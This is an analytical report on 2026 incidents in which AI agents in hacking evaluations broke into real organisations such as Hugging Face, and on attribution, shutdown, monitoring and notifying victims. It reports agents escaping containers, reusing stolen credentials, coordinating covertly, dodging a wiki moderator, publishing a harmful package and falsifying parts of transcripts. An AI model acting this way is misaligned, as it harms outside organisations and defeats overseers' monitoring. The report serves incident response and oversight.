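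The four-day gap after the announcement is the easiest to shorten. Hugging Face had said publicly that the intruder was an AI agent system, apparently built on security-research tooling, and that it had attacked over a weekend. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test during the same week. On 16 July, it could have begun searching that week's runs for any mention of Hugging Face.

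### Attribution without a confession

A victim can learn a lot about an AI intruder without learning who sent it. Hugging Face could tell from the number of actions and the use of many short-lived machines that it was dealing with an automated system. Its later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026; quoted at length in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agent had left on an outside sandbox, then checked them against the company's own records. Some of the actions were submissions to an evaluation, a hint that AI testing was involved.

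None of this identified the operator. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Knowing the model would have been of limited help, because once a model is on sale, its customers are as likely to be suspects as its developer, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, came out publicly in July.

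The developer can answer questions that the victim can't. Its transcripts show which model was running, what instructions it had and whether a person was directing it. The developer can also check whether other runs did the same thing, and only it can confirm that the runs have stopped. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face as accounts of one intrusion from opposite ends, with OpenAI supplying the part that Hugging Face could not.

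A developer's denial that its model was the attacker is harder to rely on than an admission, because the developer's search may have missed relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but caution that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. A developer that reports no match should therefore state which runs and dates it searched.

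The evidence that emerged on 20 July varied in strength. OpenAI says the two stolen credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is appropriate, since agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where an unrelated thief could also have found them. A credential that existed only inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence, because both companies could have it only if the intruder had taken it from there.

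The shared Organization 1 account is also inconclusive, because the agents had found its login details in a public archive of leaked text and somebody else might have been using it at the same time. The hostname is better evidence. It belonged to a particular machine inside OpenAI, and it is hard to see how it got into Hugging Face's investigation unless traffic or files had come from there. Together, the three traces were unlikely to be a coincidence.

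OpenAI's records also contained earlier activity that an investigator could have mistaken for the July intrusion. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents in an unrelated research workload used exposed Hugging Face user credentials to create a repository and a small web application on the platform without authorisation. An investigator who searched the logs for "Hugging Face" would have found this activity. OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the July incident, but still needed to explain it to Hugging Face as a separate event.

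Matching the time as well as the target would have ruled out that error. A reliable match needs at least one trace that outsiders could not easily have obtained, and times that agree to within minutes. Investigators on both sides should also write down what they have before they see the other side's list, because people who already suspect a connection can easily read one into ambiguous records.

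A developer needs to meet this standard before finding that its model was responsible, but it does not need to meet it before first warning the other organisation. OpenAI was right to contact Hugging Face about the credentials before it knew that its models had carried out the attack. It would have taken longer to be sure if it had waited, because Hugging Face's reply supplied the missing evidence.

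### Stopping the runs and locking down the model

Five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, and broke out of a container onto the machine underneath. According to OpenAI's timeline, they read the secrets at 14:43 UTC. A pause within half an hour of the alert would probably have prevented this.

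To stop the evaluation, responders shut down the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked anyone from starting new ones. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then cut off outbound network access for all workloads in that research environment and later removed the environment's package relay.

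A shutdown has to cover everything that shares an environment with the suspect run, until staff have cleared out what that run left there. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents powered by a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Turning off only the first model would not have prevented this, and any later run with access to the same storage might have done the same.

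The model was harder to lock down than the evaluation because it had several saved versions, called checkpoints, and researchers had built other models from it. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the model family and restricted access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and the models built from it. It announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The next day staff found one more checkpoint from the same family in light use and shut it down.

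The lockdown took ten days from the alert, even though the company was trying hard. The obvious remedy is an up-to-date list of all checkpoints and derivatives and everywhere they are running. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations, which keeps the model available to investigators but makes it difficult for anyone else to restart it.

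### OpenAI's revised escalation rules

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. An automated system checks models' actions and written reasoning (their chain of thought) for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get round security. It is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

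Once paged, responders have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued after staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and others that could halt every run of a given type across the company.

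The company is drawing up severity triggers, which specify the behaviours that require escalation and the response to each. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to defeat another organisation's security. It also plans to name the teams that must take part in a response and to settle who can make the main decisions, including pausing a run, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart.

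These rules fit the actual failures quite closely. The agents used the message board to coordinate without authorisation, so a trigger for unauthorised coordination would have applied in late May and again on 27 June. On 7 July, a named person with authority to approve a restart would have had to ask what the agents had been doing with the relay before letting the tests resume.

Responders could still misapply the term "false positive". On 27 June, they correctly connected the scanning to a hacking test, and the run still continued. Under the new rule, a responder could treat such a link as a harmless explanation, close the alert as a false positive within 30 minutes and let the run go on. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert where the model stayed within its permissions, whether or not a test explains what it was doing.

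The alerts and paging are in place, but OpenAI describes the triggers and automatic shutdown as work in progress. It was developing them under commercial pressure to resume training, which is when people are most likely to make exceptions.

### Would current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company ran such monitors mostly on its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations.

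The claim is plausible. Agents reached the internet just over three days before the breach, so the monitor would have had about two days to notice. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and others called the activity unethical and declined to take part. A program that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct should flag statements this explicit.

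The test behind the claim was easier than real use would be, though. OpenAI checked its monitors against an incident it had already investigated, and it acknowledges using what it learned there to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour. It has not published how many harmless runs the monitors would also have flagged. That number matters a great deal in hacking tests, where staff who are paged every hour will soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

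Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit excluded its claims and planned fixes. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors check. SANS advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account sceptically because it was preliminary and self-reported, and this claim is also self-reported.

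Even if the claim is correct, an alarm "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach may have come too late for others. The agents entered the Modal customer's application about 44 hours before that breach and began using the Organization 1 account later the same day. An alarm 30 hours before the breach would have protected Hugging Face but not the Modal customer or Organization 1.

A page would also have given OpenAI less notice than it had. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and led human responders to the message board, but the run continued. The 30-minute rule therefore probably matters more than the improved detection, provided staff apply it to hacking tests as strictly as to anything else.

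OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. That threshold makes sense for break-outs that take great skill, but it might not cover a weaker model in a test with an accidentally open internet connection, which is how the incidents in Irregular's environment began. A better check of the monitoring would be to run it on transcripts from those incidents, which OpenAI did not use to improve it, and to publish how many attacks it caught and how many false alarms it raised.

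## Notifying the organisations that were attacked

Once a developer knows its model has been inside another organisation's systems, it has to tell that organisation, which may not have noticed. Anthropic had to do this for four incidents in the summer of 2026, and it published enough dates to show where the process worked and where it stalled.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began checking its old hacking tests on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Some transcripts were worrying enough that Anthropic stopped all hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, which had built the tests, and on Thursday 30 July it told the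 public. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

In the most serious of the three incidents, which spanned four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a harmful software package that outside machines installed. In the sixth run, it scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

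Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate the first three. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to a third party's machine. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model also collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, more than seven months after the intrusion.

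### How soon to send the first warning

A developer can warn an attacked organisation only after finding the intrusion, but it controls how long it waits after that. This delay varied widely in 2026.

| Organisation | Intrusion | Developer identified it | Organisation told | Delay after identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Same day |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's July review | April or later | 24 July | 27 July, with one not yet reached | Three days |
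| The organisation in Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | Not published |
| Four Australian government bodies | June | Mid-August | 10–24 September | About four to six weeks |

Three days, including a weekend, was fairly quick to notify the organisations of intrusions that were up to three months old. But stolen passwords can still be used over a weekend, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday, so it could probably have sent a warning of a few lines that evening.

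The Australian delay is much harder to defend. OpenAI's models entered government websites without authorisation during training and testing, including a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia. OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August, but the company notified the agencies only between 10 and 24 September, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the Medicare access to 18 June, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. OpenAI therefore told Services Australia 84 days after the access and roughly four weeks after discovering it.

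OpenAI says its models accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records, but the delay still became a political problem. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese publicly questioned the delay, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic inquiry. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it "should have handled our response better". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

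One day is a reasonable limit for warning any organisation whose systems the model entered. If stolen credentials may still work, the limit should be a few hours. Both limits should run from when the developer has good grounds to believe that the target was real. They are separate from any legal deadline and from the limits in the Shared AI Findings Exchange, an August 2026 draft scheme for confidential incident reports.

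### What the first notice should contain

The recipient needs information it can act on that day, and most of it is in the transcript.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Names of the systems and accounts that the model reached | Start looking in the right place |
| Start and end times, with the time zone | Search its own logs for the same period |
| Data the model read or copied, and where any copies are now | Work out whose information is at risk and ask for the copies' return or deletion |
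| Anything the model changed, deleted or left behind | Restore lost records and remove what the model added |
| Stolen credentials that may still work | Replace those first |
| Whether the activity has stopped, and how the developer knows | Decide whether to take systems offline |
| A named contact who answers at any hour | Ask questions without going through customer support |
| What the developer does not yet know, and when it will write again | Avoid treating a first estimate as final |

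Developers should take particular care to report deletions promptly, because many organisations overwrite old backups on a fixed schedule. In July, Anthropic publicly mentioned the database that Claude had reached but did not mention lost records. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have told the affected company about this privately in July. If it didn't, that company lost several weeks in which it could have restored the records.

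The developer should identify each stolen credential in the notice by its account, its purpose or its last few characters, because emailing the full password or key would create another copy for someone to steal. When stating that the activity has stopped, the developer should specify which runs it has stopped and whether anything the model left behind might still be active, because switching off the model does not remove a program or an account that it created.

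The first notice can leave out why the model attacked. In July Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what Claude said it believed, and it attributes the limits of its early analysis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was worthwhile, but the affected organisations could have replaced their passwords without an explanation of why the model attacked.

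A developer should be equally cautious about calling its search complete. Anthropic's July review used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed an incident that was already six months old. In the notice, the developer can state which runs and dates it has searched and promise to write again if it finds more incidents.

### Reaching the right people

An unexpected message from an AI company, reporting a break-in and asking for an urgent reply, looks a lot like a scam. The developer should use the organisation's published security contact if it has one and follow up by telephone. It can also post a reference number on its own website, so that the recipient can confirm the notice without clicking anything in the email. If the model got into the organisation's email or administrator accounts, the developer should make first contact by telephone, because other intruders may have got in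 the same way and may be reading the messages.

When the model has used somebody's account on an outside service, the developer needs to notify the service and the account holder separately. This is because the service can lock the account within minutes, while the holder is more likely to know what was in it and where else the same password works.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the credentials for the four accounts OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face incident were already exposed on the public internet. Stopping the run does not prevent anyone else from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, had found OpenAI's agents searching the open web for exposed access keys and reusing them. The owner of an exposed key urgently needs to know that it is exposed, even if the agent did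 nothing harmful with it.

Some organisations don't answer. Anthropic was still trying to reach its third victim on 30 July, six days after identifying the incident. A developer that gets no reply can ask the company that hosts the organisation's website or cloud account to forward a message, since the host has billing contacts. It can also ask a national incident response team to pass on the warning, and ask the service that issued a stolen key to revoke it. It must not re-enter the organisation's systems through the vulnerability the model used, even to leave a message or repair the damage, because that would be another unauthorised entry.

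A developer should log when it sent each notification and, in a separate column, when a person replied, because a message that was sent may not have been read. In July, Anthropic wrote that it had notified all three organisations on 27 July, but also that it had been able to reach two. Its September statement that it had "notified all affected parties" therefore does not establish that somebody at each organisation read the message.

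### Victims that nobody can identify

The package that Claude published created a harder problem. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, believing or at least stating that the registry was part of the exercise. In the roughly one hour the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure.

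Anthropic counted the security company as one of the three affected organisations. In its public statements, Anthropic does not say who owned the other 14 systems or whether it could identify the owners. Some of these systems may also have belonged to security companies, since Anthropic mentions automated scanners installing the package. One company may have owned several of them. But an owner who ran the package on an ordinary work computer may have lost credentials too.

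The developer should first look at what the package sent back. Data from an infected machine often includes a user name, a computer name or a network address, and any of these may lead to the owner. If there is only a network address, the internet provider or hosting company responsible for it can usually tell which customer was using it at the time. The provider may refuse to name the customer, for good privacy reasons, but it can still pass on a warning.

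PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, and Anthropic later sent the PyPI team indicators of compromise, the traces that show an intruder was present. Removal stops new downloads from the registry but does not help machines that have already run the package, and copies may remain in companies' private stores of downloaded packages.

Besides deleting the file, a registry can prevent anyone from publishing under the same name and keep a copy for investigators. It can check its download records, which may contain network addresses even though downloading a package doesn't require an account. It can also alert the security companies and other bulk users that fetch every new release. These users may well account for several of the 15 systems. Many organisations run tools that compare their installed software with public lists of harmful packages, so adding the package to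 those lists would warn some owners whom neither the registry nor the developer can identify.

For everyone else, the developer has to publish a short notice. It should give the package's name and versions, the hour in which it was available, what it collected and how to check for it. Publishing these details carries little risk once the package is gone. Anthropic released the transcript of the run so that other researchers could build on its analysis, but someone who wants to know whether a computer is infected should not have to read a record of many hours of work by an AI model.

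### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI faced the same task on a much larger scale. Zahn reports that by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify more. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes of material and uses about 7,000 advanced chips, with computing costing more than $500,000 a day. The review works backwards, month by month, from the Hugging Face incident. After a broad search, AI systems make three passes to narrow the results, and human investigators examine each case that remains.

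OpenAI keeps a running account of its findings on its web page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) explains that the company sends notices on a rolling basis instead of waiting for its review to finish. It starts with cases in which a model may have got past an organisation's security controls, made an online service less available, or otherwise negatively affected an outside website or service. If it can't tell whether data was meant to be public, it leans towards sending a notice.

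OpenAI sorts the activity into five categories. Four are familiar security problems: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting commands or database queries, and accessing the internals of a running program. The fifth, which OpenAI calls "agent spam", is agents posting material on outside websites, which may alter information there and require cleanup.

In late May, OpenAI's agents started posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Willison gives a timeline based on the report by the Nightingale Collective, the researchers who uncovered the case. A moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The public explanation came in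 the Nightingale Collective's report on 4 September, three months after the moderator's first clean-up.

OpenAI has partly explained why such cases went unreported. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated alignment failures largely as a research question and reported its findings in publications such as system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. It used a normal security response for Hugging Face because the security damage there was obvious. Research publications are a reasonable way to inform other researchers, but a wiki moderator trying to trace the source of spam is unlikely to read a system card.

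In an update on 25 September, OpenAI said it had also found 53 instances in which its agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, and OpenAI had worked with the hosts to remove most of the content. The people who provided the images should also receive a notice, because anyone with an unlisted link can open it.

Many of the affected websites belong to governments, universities and public agencies, which OpenAI attributes partly to research agents looking for authoritative sources. They include several US government websites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). A developer can therefore often find an official contact fairly easily. The organisation may also have to brief a minister the same day, so it needs to know whether the model bypassed a control or only read a public page.

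### Everyone touched, or only those harmed?

OpenAI said in a statement that Muncaster quotes that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident. It promised a framework. The main disagreement is over how serious an event must be before a developer has to tell the affected organisation.

One reason to notify every organisation that was attacked is that the developer can't fully assess the harm. A transcript may show that a model opened a file, but only the file's owner can reliably judge whether its contents were sensitive. If notification depended on harm, the developer would decide whether the victim hears about the attack, even though it has its own reputation to protect.

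Small events can also be part of a larger incident. A few strange edits on one wiki look like ordinary spam. Fortune reported that outside researchers had found 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had used, with activity before and after the period covered by the original report. A site owner who learns that an AI laboratory was responsible can provide evidence that the laboratory lacks.

However, a rule that required notice of every contact would soon become impractical. In one run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. Strangers constantly scan most machines on the public internet, so sending 9,000 notices about it would waste a lot of security staff's time. Small organisations might pay a consultant to investigate a scan that did no harm. Recipients would learn to ignore notices, and routine notices could delay urgent ones.

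Notifying many organisations creates risks for the developer too. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, reported that the company's legal exposure was growing after it had alerted more than 100 organisations. The public may also mistake the number of notices for the number of break-ins. OpenAI stressed that a notice does not mean that its agents saw private information or compromised a system, but a large total still makes an alarming headline.

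The risk of legal claims is a weak reason for a developer not to notify an organisation, since anyone with a valid claim should be able to learn of it. But if every notice could lead to a claim, a developer may search its old transcripts less thoroughly, and outsiders would not easily notice. That is a good reason to make the search compulsory, but it does little to justify letting the developer raise the threshold for notification.

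The best threshold for notifying an organisation is an unauthorised effect, whether or not the developer believes it did harm. An organisation should get its own notice if the model bypassed a control, used somebody's credential, obtained non-public data, changed or posted anything without permission, or disrupted a service. Scans and failed attempts don't need individual notices. The developer can publish the dates and network addresses involved, so that anyone can check for a match, and answer questions from those who find one. OpenAI's criteria are close to this, provided that OpenAI always treats agent spam as a negative effect on the website.

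### An invented example with 120 organisations

Suppose a developer finds traces of its agents at 120 outside organisations. The numbers and deadlines in this example are invented. The developer sorts the organisations into tiers of urgency by what could still go wrong, and puts doubtful cases in the more urgent tier. The deadline for notifying each organisation runs from when an investigator confirms that the organisation is real.

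| Tier | What puts an organisation there | Number | First notice | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stolen or exposed credential may still work, or something the model left behind may still be running | 8 | Within 4 hours, by telephone and in writing | Contact the host or the service that issued the credential within another 4 hours |
| 2 | The model read, copied, changed or deleted non-public data, but its access has ended | 17 | Within 24 hours | Contact the host and a national response team the next day |
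| 3 | The model bypassed a control or disrupted a service, with no sign that it obtained non-public data | 30 | Within 3 days | Try a second channel, then the host |
| 4 | Agent spam only | 40 | Within 7 days, with a list of the posts | Ask the site's host to pass on the list |
| 5 | Scans or failed attempts only | 25 | No individual notice; public list of dates and addresses within 14 days | Not applicable |

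The developer therefore has to send 95 individual notices. If each of the 25 notices in the first two tiers takes two hours, including finding a contact and having a colleague check the facts, those tiers would take 50 hours. The third tier would take another 30 hours at one hour per notice, and the fourth would take 20 at half an hour per notice. Eight people working eight-hour days could finish all 100 hours of work before the end of the second day, and could complete the first tier in two hours.

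If the team notified only organisations with stolen data or open risks, it would send 25 notices and save 50 hours of work. That is a small saving for a company that can spend half a million dollars a day on the search. If the estimates are half what they should be, the team would need to work about twelve and a half hours on the first day, or get some help, to meet the 24-hour deadline.

This order differs from OpenAI's published one, which begins with what the model did. The first tier might include a small shop whose exposed key an agent used once, harmlessly. The shop would rank low by past damage, but a criminal could use the same key at any time. A ministry whose data the agent read in June, through a hole that has since closed, belongs in the second tier and can wait until the next morning, but not four weeks.

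The developer can move an organisation to a different tier based on its reply. A hospital in the third tier might find patients' names on the page that the agent opened, in which case the developer moves the hospital to the second tier and sends a fuller account within a day. A company on the public list for the fifth tier might check its logs and discover that one of the supposedly failed attempts succeeded.

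## Coordinating when several developers and suppliers are involved

A developer handling an incident alone can decide which affected organisations to contact first and set its own deadlines. It can no longer decide these alone when the same fault has sent other companies' models into outside systems, because each company holds part of the evidence and any of them can make the matter public. This happened in the summer of 2026 with Irregular, the evaluation contractor that ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

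### One fault, four developers

The testing firm, Irregular, had unintentionally left internet access open during its tests, and models from all four developers entered the systems of real organisations, including at least one with the same name as the fictional target. Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Google's Gemini guessed a password at one company and used publicly available login details at two others (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

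Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular then told three other developers. Constantin wrote that Irregular told all four in late July, but Anthropic maintains that neither company had known about the open connection before Anthropic's own review. Irregular's account fits this, since Irregular says it contained the problem after working on it with a customer.

| Date | Who told whom | Source |
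|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and wrote to three affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular told Meta and Google | Sabin; The Irish Times |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public and named Irregular | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI told the public | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed its case to the press | Martin |
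| 7 August | Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected | Martin |
| Mid-August | Irregular published its own findings | Irregular |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its case | Sabin |

Irregular called OpenAI two days after Anthropic notified it, which was reasonably quick. Anthropic did less well by letting a weekend pass before notifying Irregular. Irregular's tests are short enough that another client could have run a whole set that weekend with the connection still open, though nobody has reported that this happened. Anthropic could have removed the risk by phoning Irregular on the Friday and asking it to stop everything, without yet explaining anything else.

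### What Irregular disclosed in August

On 7 August Martin asked Irregular whether the three developers then known to the public were the only ones with the problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson said that there were no open issues, but wouldn't clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. Irregular had told Google about a week earlier, so it already knew that the three were not the only ones.

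Irregular's mid-August post made matters worse. In the opening, Irregular wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", although Google did not comment publicly for another month. Further down, it wrote more accurately that it had given "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures, but anyone who read the opening would have concluded that the list of developers was complete.

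Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could still have told Martin that other clients were affected and that it had informed them, without naming them. Readers might have guessed that Google was one of them, since few companies build models of this kind, but sparing Google embarrassment is a poor reason to make a misleading statement.

Security specialists criticised the post for other reasons. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular had treated several incidents as one issue because they shared a cause. He also pointed out that the post contained nothing an outsider could check, such as dates or the names of people responsible for the fixes.

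The missing count leaves it unclear how many organisations were affected. The developers' accounts add up to nine: four for Anthropic, including the January case it found later, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. But all four developers describe a real company or website with the same name as the fictional target. If they all mean the same company, the total is six. Some overlap is likely, because Irregular writes that "different models" attacked the same domain and that a few of its customers were involved.

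That company may therefore have had as many as four intruders. A notice from Anthropic would cover only what Claude did. If the company replaced the passwords Claude took and then stopped investigating, it might have missed an account another developer's model had used. Nobody can rule this out from the public record, and no developer could have ruled it out from its own transcripts.

### Google's reasons for silence

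Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google had not considered the episode an example of misalignment and called it "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Verge. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately".

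Stopping was better than carrying on, and Adkins told Sabin that her team had contacted the affected organisations. If her team did so promptly, Google met its most urgent obligation. But Google's explanation is about the model's intentions, while the case for publishing was that a fault at a shared supplier had let models into real companies. Other developers and testers could learn from that whether or not Gemini meant well. A password-guessing attack on a company that never agreed to a test is also hard to call appropriate, even if the attacker leaves once inside.

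### Why they published separately, and what a joint date would have changed

Anthropic had good reasons to disclose first. It had found the incidents itself and could disclose them before a journalist did. Its announcement also explained how its case differed from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic later had to revise its explanation of why Claude attacked, which was a disadvantage of going first. But its disclosure also put pressure on everyone else, because once Anthropic had named Irregular, reporters knew to question Irregular's other clients.

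OpenAI disclosed the Irregular case and the AISI tests in a single post when the much larger Hugging Face story was already public, so the extra embarrassment was probably small. Meta disclosed its case a day later. With three rivals in the news, Google could hope that nobody would find the fourth case, and disclosing it would mainly have brought Google a share of the blame. The case became public after seven weeks, and by then Google's silence was part of the story.

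Irregular had more to lose than its clients. It had raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its customers were the developers whose models it tested. On 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) already presented the company as the common link. A business in that position has a strong incentive to describe one old, solved problem and to avoid naming a client that hasn't spoken publicly.

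The developers also disagreed, at least in tone, about whose fault it was. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while OpenAI and Meta blamed the configuration of the test environment. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and so had different expectations of how the tests would run. A joint statement would have forced their lawyers to agree on who was at fault, or at least on wording that left the question open.

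If the five companies had agreed to publish on 7 August, a week after the last developer heard from Irregular, Anthropic would have published eight days later than it did, OpenAI three days later and Meta two days later. Google would have published six weeks earlier. Irregular says it had resolved the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so the delay would not have left that connection open.

A joint announcement would have given one count of victims and one description of the cause. Separate announcements confused even people who followed the story closely. The Next Web's *The AI hacking story was never about the models* (2026) presented the disclosures as a single failure at Irregular, and included the Hugging Face break-in even though it began in OpenAI's own environment. The article was right about the supplier problem, but a reader who believed its account would think that fixing Irregular's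 tests would have protected Hugging Face.

The main drawback of a joint date would have been losing Anthropic's early public warning, which encouraged other laboratories to review their own tests. Eight days is a long time to wait if somebody else has the same fault. The companies could have reduced this problem by privately alerting other developers and testers. A harder problem is that Google saw no need for any disclosure. If the agreement had required everyone's consent, Google could have blocked or delayed disclosure, and the public might have learned less by 7 August than it did. A joint date is worth having only if it is soon and no single company can veto it.

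### JFrog and the flaws in Artifactory

The Hugging Face case involved a different kind of supplier, JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the package relay inside OpenAI's sandbox. Ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) worked much as intended with JFrog. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July, reported others as it found them, and helped JFrog reproduce the problems and test the patches. On 21 July OpenAI publicly described the relay only as "third-party software".

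By 28 July JFrog had confirmed that the software was Artifactory. In a post about Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, Willison noted that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. That release came at most 22 days after the first report, about half of CERT/CC's default disclosure period. The agents may not have used all eight, because OpenAI also had its own models search important parts of its infrastructure for weaknesses.

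Prompt reporting did not make it safe to restart the tests. OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, one day after its first report, which gave JFrog almost no time to look for related weaknesses. On 8 July the agents started using a separate flaw in the same product. When agents have found one flaw in a product by persistent searching, the vendor is well placed to judge whether more are likely, so the developer should ask the vendor before giving the agents access to the product again.

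Besides describing the flaw, as a standard bug report does, the developer should tell the vendor that a model has exploited it and exactly where. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory to get out, then used other weaknesses to enter Hugging Face. If JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had heard only that its product was involved in an attack on an outside company, it might have thought that someone was attacking its customers one after another.

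JFrog's customers could still have been at risk. From 9 to 13 July the agents kept material for attacking Artifactory in an account at Organization 1, the unnamed outside service. OpenAI later worked to preserve and remove publicly accessible files there, but anyone who found them before then could have copied them. A vendor that knows this can release the update sooner and tell customers to check for intruders as well as install it. The vendor doesn't need the affected organisation's name, so the developer can leave it out unless that organisation agrees to be named.

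### Modal and Organization 1

Modal and Organization 1 were in an awkward position because the agents used their services without breaking into them. The application the agents took over at Modal belonged to a customer and required no login, and Modal has confirmed that its platform and the barriers between customers were not breached. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the one user's account. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reported the break-in at Modal's customer on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's first announcement.

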